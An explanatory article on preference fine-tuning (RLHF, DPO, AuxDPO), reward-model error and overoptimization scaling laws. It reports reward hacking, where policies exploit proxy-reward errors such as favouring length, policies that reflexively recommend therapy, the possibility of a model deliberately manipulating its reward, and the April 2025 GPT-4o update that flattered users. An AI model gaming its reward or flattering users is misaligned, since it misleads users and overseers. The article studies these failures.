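# Fine-tuning language models on human preferences when the reward model is wrong

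## How preference fine-tuning works and how its reward model can be wrong

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. It picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but a good continuation of a text is not necessarily a helpful or safe answer to a question. Developers therefore train the model further, and much of this post-training uses people's comparisons of pairs of answers to make the preferred kind more likely. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The language model then trains on scores for answers that no person has compared, so errors in the reward model pass into the language model.

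In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is a policy, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x.

### The standard pipeline

Most later work follows the steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref. Later training starts from π_ref and keeps the model close to it. Bai, Jones and colleagues, however, did not use a separate supervised stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

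Next, OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each task produced from 6 to 36. Asking people to compare responses is practical because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, qualities such as tone and harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate, and people find it easier to judge two drafts than to write an ideal one.

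The pairs then train the reward model r(x, y). Most RLHF work links scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 0 means an even split, a difference of 1 means 73% against 27%, and a difference of 3 means about 95% against 5%. Only differences count. Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. To fit the scores, developers minimise a cross-entropy loss,

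L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where y_w is the response that the labeler chose, y_l is the one the labeler rejected, and E is the average over the dataset. The loss is close to zero when chosen responses score far above rejected ones, and it keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in the wrong order. In practice the reward model is itself a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with an output of one number. OpenAI used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for its policy of 175 billion, because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

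In the last step the policy learns to score well. Training maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with prompts from a dataset and responses from the policy itself. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference would seldom give. The weight β sets the price of such departures. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

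Two algorithms are common for this step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), samples responses and uses a second learned network to predict their scores. It makes responses that score better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, and clips the update so that moving the policy far in one step brings no extra benefit. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

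### The optimal policy, and training without a reward model

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_r) + β log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π_r. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then normalised.

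Suppose that 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so that the reward gap is 1, and that the reference policy gives each answer half the time. With β = 0.5 and a correct reward model, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/0.5), about 7.4, and the policy picks A 88% of the time. If the reward model instead puts B one point above A, the policy picks A 12% of the time. A smaller β increases both the benefit of a correct reward model and the harm from a reversed one. At β = 0.25, the policy picks A 98% of the time with the correct model and 2% with the reversed one. A larger β reduces both effects, and at β = 2 the figures are 62% and 38%.

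The reference policy matters as much as the reward. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the same result in terms of human choices: if a share α of people prefer A, the trained policy's odds of A over B equal the reference policy's odds times (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). If the reference policy in the example had favoured B by ten to one, then with a perfect reward model and β = 0.5, the trained policy would still choose A only 42% of the time. A policy can therefore keep favouring the less popular answer even when its reward is correct.

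Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the formula for π_r in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, since it runs over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference of their rewards, so it cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in the place of π_r, gives the DPO loss:

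L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))]

Training on this loss doesn't require a separate reward model or new responses from the policy. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implied rewards rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate. The derivation assumes that Bradley-Terry holds and that the policy can take the form π_r. If the network can't represent π_r, DPO and two-step RLHF no longer optimize toward the same policy.

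### How often one policy beats another

Some methods do without scores and aim directly at being preferred. For that they need a definition of preference between two policies, which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

This is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′ for the same randomly drawn prompt. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, set π′ to the reference policy and train π to maximise this probability. Win rates in evaluations estimate the same quantity, usually with a language model as the judge.

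A large change in behaviour can produce a modest win rate. In the example above, the policy that picks A 88% of the time beats the 50/50 reference in 59% of comparisons, and the policy with the reversed reward wins 41%. Even a policy that always answered A would win only 62%, because people are divided about A and B and the reference also gives A half the time.

When Bradley-Terry holds and training can choose any policy, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the one people prefer to every other. Under a constraint, these can be different policies. Munos and colleagues show this with three responses scored 0, log 9 and log 2, allowing only policies that give the response scored 0 exactly twice as often as the one scored log 9. Mixing those two responses earns an expected reward of 0.73, while always giving the response scored log 2 earns 0.69. Yet people would narrowly prefer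 the second policy, in 50 of 99 comparisons. The rankings differ because an occasional very high score raises the average reward more than it raises the number of wins. The KL penalty acts as a soft constraint, so the same thing can happen in ordinary RLHF.

### Where developers still use learned rewards

Many training runs now use rewards that do not come from human comparisons. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. For open-ended tasks, developers also write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and its verdicts are combined into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes the reward depend strongly on the judge. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on such rewards as a standard stage,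 and its own runs drop the KL penalty.

Technical reports from 2026 still describe training on learned preferences, mostly for qualities that no program can check. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA applies RLHF as a distinct stage after training on verifiable rewards, to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that judges responses by producing text, to compare every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses verifiers for logic, code and science, a generative reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks without a checkable answer, and a rubric judge for research reports. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, reward models that score outcomes, and generative reward models. It describes rules as precise, and generative reward models as resistant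 to exploitation but more variable in their scores.

### Five sources of error

A reward model can get a gap wrong for several reasons, and only one of them goes away with more data.

The most basic problem is that people's preferences may not fit any set of scores. Munos and colleagues imagine three people who rank three responses in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer response 1 to 2, two out of three prefer 2 to 3, and two out of three prefer 3 to 1. No scores can match these majorities, because response 1 would have to score higher than 2, 2 higher than 3, and 3 higher than 1. A Bradley-Terry model can still be fitted, but they prove that the best fit, even with unlimited data, reproduces only each response's average chance of beating a response drawn from the training distribution. If the three responses appear equally often, that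 average is one half for each, so the scores tie and the model predicts 50% where the true figure is 67%. The ranking also depends on how often the developers sampled each response. If response 2 appears twice as often as either of the others, response 1 scores highest and response 3 lowest, even though people's preferences are unchanged and most prefer 3 to 1.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, also question the assumption that a preference depends only on the prompt and the two responses, and not on earlier interactions between the person and the system. Raters also differ in expertise, attention and values, so a single score describes an average that may suit none of the groups. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be that average, a subgroup's preference or something personal to each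 user. The choice depends partly on what developers want, which collecting more data would not settle.

Even when people's preferences follow an underlying score, the reward model may have no setting of its parameters that reproduces it. A simple reward model is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the text, 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. If those features don't reflect whether a cited source exists, no choice of weights can reward real citations over invented ones. Training on more comparisons moves such a model toward its best approximation of the score on the sampled responses, but can't remove the error that remains. A larger class of reward functions can help, though it needs more data to fit.

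Estimation error from limited data is the only error that more data fixes. For the pair that people prefer by 73% to 27%, a single rater will choose the less popular response 27% of the time, a majority of three raters 18% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 5%. Reward models do better than a separate vote on each pair because they pool information across similar prompts, but they also improve with more data. In standard theory, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. According to Liu and colleagues' analysis, pairs contribute little if nearly everyone agrees on them or if the two responses differ little in the features the model uses. The benefit of more data also depends on coverage, because comparisons between the reference policy's responses may reveal little about the unusual responses that a trained policy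 ends up producing.

Labels get flipped when raters misread a response or click on the wrong one. Suppose that one label in ten, at random, records the opposite of what the rater thinks. The 73% then appears as 68%, the fitted gap settles at 0.77 instead of 1, and with β = 0.5 the policy picks A 82% of the time instead of 88%. More data with the same flip rate will not bring the gap back to 1 unless the method knows or can estimate that rate. Random flips at a constant rate below one half only weaken a preference, but mistakes that favor one kind of answer, such as longer ones, can reverse it. Flips are hard to correct because they look just like honest disagreement in the data. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a figure that does not separate carelessness from differences of taste.

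Finally, the reference policy can be wrong. In theory, π_ref is both the model that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to and the model that generated the responses people compared. In public datasets, as Xu and colleagues note, the responses often come from a different language model or from a mixture of several. DPO is sensitive to this because its expression for the reward includes π_ref. PPO fits the reward without π_ref, but its penalty still pulls the policy towards whatever reference it has. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute to imitate the preferred responses. Collecting more preference labels does not correct a bad reference. A substitute would improve with more responses from the true source, but only as far as one network can imitate that source.

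### What "robust" means

A method is robust to the failure of an assumption if its result stays reasonably close to the right one when that assumption fails. Calling a method robust means little without naming the assumption. For example, Xu and colleagues class PPO-based training as robust to a wrong reference policy but not to a wrong reward or preference model. They class DPO as robust to a wrong reward model, because it doesn't fit a separate one, but not to a wrong reference policy or to preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model.

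Standard RLHF treats the fitted reward as if it were the true one, and its main safeguard is the KL penalty. The penalty for a given departure from the reference model is the same whether the reward model was trained on thousands of similar responses or none. Robust methods add to or replace this safeguard by changing the loss, the reward signal, or the constraint. Methods that change the loss may, for example, allow for a share of flipped labels, or add a second preference model to make the estimate less variable, as Ye and colleagues do. Methods that change the reward signal average several reward models, subtract a margin where the score is uncertain, or train on the lowest score that is plausible given the data. Methods that change the constraint keep the policy closer to responses that the comparisons cover.

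Lower rewards and tighter constraints also give up some of the gain where the reward model was right, as the case of β = 2 showed. Ye and colleagues prove that their altered loss avoids this drawback in the limit of large data. In that limit, it does as well as the standard loss if the reward and preference models are correct, and if either is wrong, its estimates vary less and the resulting policy falls less far short of the best one.

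## How training against a flawed reward makes answers worse

A reward model that ranks most responses correctly can still train a policy to give worse answers. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. Researchers call the score used in training the proxy reward because it stands in for what people want. They call it overoptimization when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls.

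### How high scores pick out errors

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model adds an independent normal error of the same size. With n = 100, the winning response scores about 3.5 above the average but is only 1.8 better than average, because the rest of its score is error. With a perfect reward model, the winning response would be 2.5 better than average.

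*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that in this setting expected quality always rises with the score. Each additional point of score raises expected quality by the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error, a ratio of one half here. Independent errors of this sort make selection by score less effective but never make answers worse on average.

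In practice, the reward model's error often depends on the response. Gao and colleagues imagine comparison data in which longer answers are always better, so the reward model learns to reward length. A policy can then keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps, into a range that the comparison data didn't cover. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

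Bai and colleagues had a similar problem with harmlessness. Some of their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Raters had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the harmlessness data showed what to avoid but contained little information about how to reply well to a harmful request. The policies' harmlessness scores ended up in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had the least training data.

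*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows with a small example how such errors can reverse the effect of training. A reference policy has three possible responses to a prompt, which it gives 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is a weighted average of this chance (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%) that is strongest in the third response, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

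On the reference policy's own responses this reward looks good. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, and it puts the two common responses in the right order. Its one serious mistake concerns a response that hardly ever appears. Putting these numbers into the formula for the optimal policy, in which each probability is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), gives the following results:

| KL weight β | Share of the third response | Average reward | Acceptance rate |
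|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 82% |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 78% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 55% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 40% |

Mild training improves the policy by moving probability from the second response to the first. With a weaker penalty, probability moves to the third response, which the reward model overrates. Below a β of about 0.008, the policy is worse than it was before training, even though its average reward has kept rising. Testing the reward model on the reference policy's responses would give little warning, because only one in fifty of them is the third response.

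### Scoring a policy with a second reward model

The most direct way to detect overoptimization is to save copies of the policy during training and have people compare their answers. This is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also tried a cheaper test, modelled on the use of held-out test data in supervised learning. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the results with the other.

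The reward model used in training and the held-out reward model gave the policy similar scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the one used in training gave a higher average score. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that larger reward models were more robust, and that policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

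The test can miss errors, as they acknowledge. Both reward models learned from the same raters judging the same kinds of responses, so they may overrate the same things. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, for example, both halves of the data will contain that preference and the two scores will rise together. Close agreement between the scores is therefore only weak evidence against overoptimization, though a gap is good evidence of it.

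During much of training, the reward also rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Bai and colleagues' explanation is that, for a small change in the policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to the change itself because nobody had yet optimised the starting policy for that reward. Later studies used the square root of the KL divergence to measure how far a policy had moved.

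### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how quality itself changes along this path, but measuring it with human raters would have taken a very large number of labels. They instead used a reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, treating its scores as the truth and calling them the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

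In both cases the gold reward rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy reward kept going up. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and with the initial policy's reward set to zero, the gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a describes how quickly quality improves at the start, and b how strongly the errors build up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = a/(2b). The whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

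These are empirical fits, and the second can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the first using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

Larger proxy models did better. As their size increased, b fell smoothly in both settings, while a hardly changed for reinforcement learning. More data also helped, though the trend was less smooth. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

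The size of the policy had little effect on overoptimization, though the researchers compared only two sizes. A policy of 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, so equal KL divergences do not mean equal amounts of optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

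The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is another GPT-3 reward model rather than a person, so it may share errors with its proxies. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they want. Shared errors and this omission would both make the measured problem smaller than the real one. The curves also describe policies that found the proxy's errors through ordinary training. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for a more capable model that deliberately manipulates its reward.

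### What later experiments changed

Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but they show the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants: IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a fixed margin, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They tried seven values of β for each method. In place of the gold reward, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

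Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was more resistant, especially with IPO. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in the square root of KL did about as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula. Among policies of the same size, the accuracy of a policy's implied rewards on preference pairs did not predict its win rate.

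Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the trained policy. Suppose one rater prefers response 1 to response 2, another prefers 2 to 1, and nobody has compared either with response 3. If the reference policy gives responses 1 and 2 equally often, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy also gives them equally often. The trained policy could give each half the time, or it could almost never give either and put nearly all the probability on response 3. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

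One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. About once a week, Bai and colleagues had their best current policies talk to raters, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrained both the reward model and the policy. They did this to get more data on high-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is b·d·log k higher than with a single stage. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Each added stage helps less, with the second adding 0.69·b·d and the fourth adding 0.29·b·d.

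*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated training with a simulated gold reward. Overoptimization weakened with each iteration as the reward models came closer to the gold reward, but the improvement began to level off after three iterations and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each iteration from the original policy was the most robust choice, but it left less room for improvement because the policy could not build on earlier gains.

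Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no method can improve the average reward by more than

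σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the probability that a given response is a possible answer to the current prompt. The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. In this formula, even if every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about a quarter. The KL divergence worth spending grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Spending more brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

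Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and measured the peak gold reward. A curve in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% or 96% with noisy ones. Curves in M or √M fitted far worse, but a curve in log M fitted nearly as well and was statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy. The experiment selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training policies, so the √log M rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

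Larger reward models and more comparisons reduce overoptimization in most of these experiments. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that scaling up is not always feasible, and studies combining several reward models instead.

### When a KL penalty does not help

The evidence that the KL penalty improves the result is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward than one trained without it. They caution that this could depend on their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. Bai and colleagues used a weight of only 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At a KL divergence below 100, the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1.

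The penalty can also fail in principle. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that with a heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and being no better than it.

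The proof constructs such a policy. Let p(t) be the probability that the error exceeds t under the reference policy. The new policy raises this probability to c/t, for some constant c, by multiplying the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor and scaling down the rest. Since each response in the upper group has an error above t, the group adds at least (c/t) · t = c to the average reward. The KL divergence is approximately

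(c/t) · log((c/t)/p(t))

For a heavy-tailed error, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this expression approaches zero as t increases. The gain in reward remains.

Suppose p(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, one in 100 of the new policy's responses has an error above 1,000, instead of one in a billion. This raises the average reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, one response in 100,000 has an error above a million. The average reward again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. Increasing β does not rule out such policies, because an even larger t makes the penalty negligible again. Almost all the responses are the same as before, and the rare extreme ones need not be good.

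This is impossible with a lighter tail. If p(t) = exp(−t), the same construction raises the reward by about 10 at a KL divergence of about 10, for both values of t. The limit is stricter for a normally distributed error. By the argument behind Aouad and colleagues' bound, a policy with KL divergence K can increase the average error by at most σ√(2K), where σ is now the standard deviation of the error. This is about 2% of σ when K = 0.0003.

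Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without bound. Without independence, this can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In their example, quality is normally distributed, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality and is zero for all others. Nearly all the extreme scores then belong to middling responses with large errors, so selecting for higher scores can't raise the expected quality more than one standard deviation above average.

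Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one plot for the larger model on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed score does not strictly prove that the error is light-tailed.

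If these models are typical, heavy tails are not the usual reason why quality falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the drops in quality in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depend on quality, though they could not exclude heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models. Training also need not end at one of the policies in their proof, since many others earn high rewards too. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can introduce another error where the true stakes are unbounded. For example, it would give a trading system no incentive to avoid huge losses.

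### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A poorly chosen reward can make a model noticeably more sycophantic, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT answers. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment. OpenAI published no reward curves or experiments that would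 separate the effect of the new signal from the effects of the update's other changes, such as the use of memory and fresher data.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Offline evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the new model in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release evaluations and went ahead because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good.

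## Methods without a separate reward model and what they still assume

Developers who distrust the reward model can train a policy without one. DPO trains directly on the comparisons, but its loss still assumes that preferences come from scores and that the policy can express those scores. Other methods don't assume scores and instead train the policy to produce responses that win comparisons. They can handle preferences that no reward model can represent, but they depend heavily on the reference policy, on which responses people compared, or on a learned model of preferences.

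### DPO as a projection

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses, separately for each prompt. A language model has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible prompts and responses, so changing one parameter changes the probabilities of many responses together. The rewards that a policy can imply, β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), therefore cover only a small part of all possible reward functions.

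Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse what happens when the true reward r* lies outside this part. They assume ideal data, with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For each pair, the expected DPO loss is the entropy of the true preference, which training can't change, plus the KL divergence between the true preference and the predicted one. Minimising the loss therefore means choosing, from the set R of rewards that the policy can express,

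r_DPO = argmin over r in R of Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL(P_r*(y ≻ y′ | x) ‖ P_r(y ≻ y′ | x))

where n(x, y, y′) is the number of times the data compare y with y′, and P_r is the preference that Bradley-Terry predicts from the rewards r.

DPO projects the true reward r* onto R. If r* is in R, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. If it isn't, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, and the counts determine which pairs DPO fits well. The counts reflect how developers collected the data, not how much each pair matters to users.

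Two-step RLHF trains the same limited network, but to maximize reward minus a KL penalty. Keeping the reference policy unchanged is always an option and has zero penalty. So if the reward model is accurate, the policy in the class that maximizes this objective has at least as high an expected reward as the reference. DPO doesn't guarantee this, because its loss measures how well the policy predicts comparisons rather than its expected reward.

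### An example with three responses

The main example of Gopalan and colleagues has one prompt, three responses and a policy with a single parameter θ. The true rewards are equivalent to (1, 2, 0), so people like response 2 best and response 3 least. The policy gives the responses with probabilities proportional to

(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)

The reference policy has θ = 0 and gives each response a third of the time, so its expected reward is 1. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and lowering θ does the reverse.

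This policy implies the rewards (βθ, −βθ, 0), up to a constant. No value of θ matches all the true differences in reward. Response 1 should get one point more than response 3, which requires βθ = 1. Response 2 should get two points more than response 3, which requires βθ = −2, and one point more than response 1, which requires βθ = −0.5.

Suppose almost all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. DPO then fits that pair, and βθ moves towards 1. With β = 2, θ approaches 0.5, where the policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 about 51%, 19% and 31% of the time. The expected reward falls from 1 to about 0.88, and response 2, which people like best, becomes the least likely. This happens even though the reference policy covers all three responses equally, and more data in the same proportions would not help.

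Given enough data, a separate reward model could learn all three rewards, because even rare comparisons would determine the remaining differences between them. With β = 2 and accurate rewards, RLHF would move the same one-parameter policy to θ = −0.33 and raise the expected reward to 1.13.

If every pair appears equally often in the data, DPO lowers θ and the expected reward rises. But equal counts can also lower the expected reward. Suppose the reference policy has θ = 2, so it gives response 1 in 87% of cases and response 2 in only 2%. With β = 2 and equal counts, DPO again lowers θ. Most of the probability that response 1 loses goes to response 3, the worst one, because response 2 starts out so rare. The expected reward drops from 0.90 to 0.88.

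The general analysis replaces the curved set R with a flat approximation around the reference policy, which is accurate when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference. In the three-response example, R is already flat, so the reversal happens at any β. The repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose, however, depends on the approximation.

### AuxDPO

Near the reference policy, a reward affects RLHF only through the gradient of the expected reward,

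E[r(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y | x)]

with responses from the reference policy. Two rewards with the same gradient lead to the same trained policy. Their difference δ satisfies E[δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y | x)] = 0, which means that it lies in what linear algebra calls a null space. Adding such a δ to the reward gives RLHF no reason to move the parameters.

AuxDPO adds δ to the rewards that the policy implies, and trains the policy and δ together while keeping δ in the null space. In the example, ∇log π_ref is (1, −1, 0), so δ can be any change that raises responses 1 and 2 by the same amount. The true rewards then split into two parts:

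(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The policy can express the first part, with βθ = −0.5, and δ supplies the rest. All three preferences now fit exactly, so the counts no longer matter. Gopalan and colleagues prove that any reward splits in this way under the local approximation, and that the policy's part gives the RLHF solution when β is large. In the example with β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050, close to the exact RLHF solution of −0.053. With β = 1, AuxDPO gives −0.5 and the exact solution is about −1.0, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about half as far as RLHF does.

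Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with 5 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, 5 of responses 2 and 3, and 50 of responses 1 and 3, and then with 10 of each. Their results, which correspond to β = 1, include IPO, the variant with a squared-error loss:

| Method | θ, unequal counts | Expected reward | θ, equal counts | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
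| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

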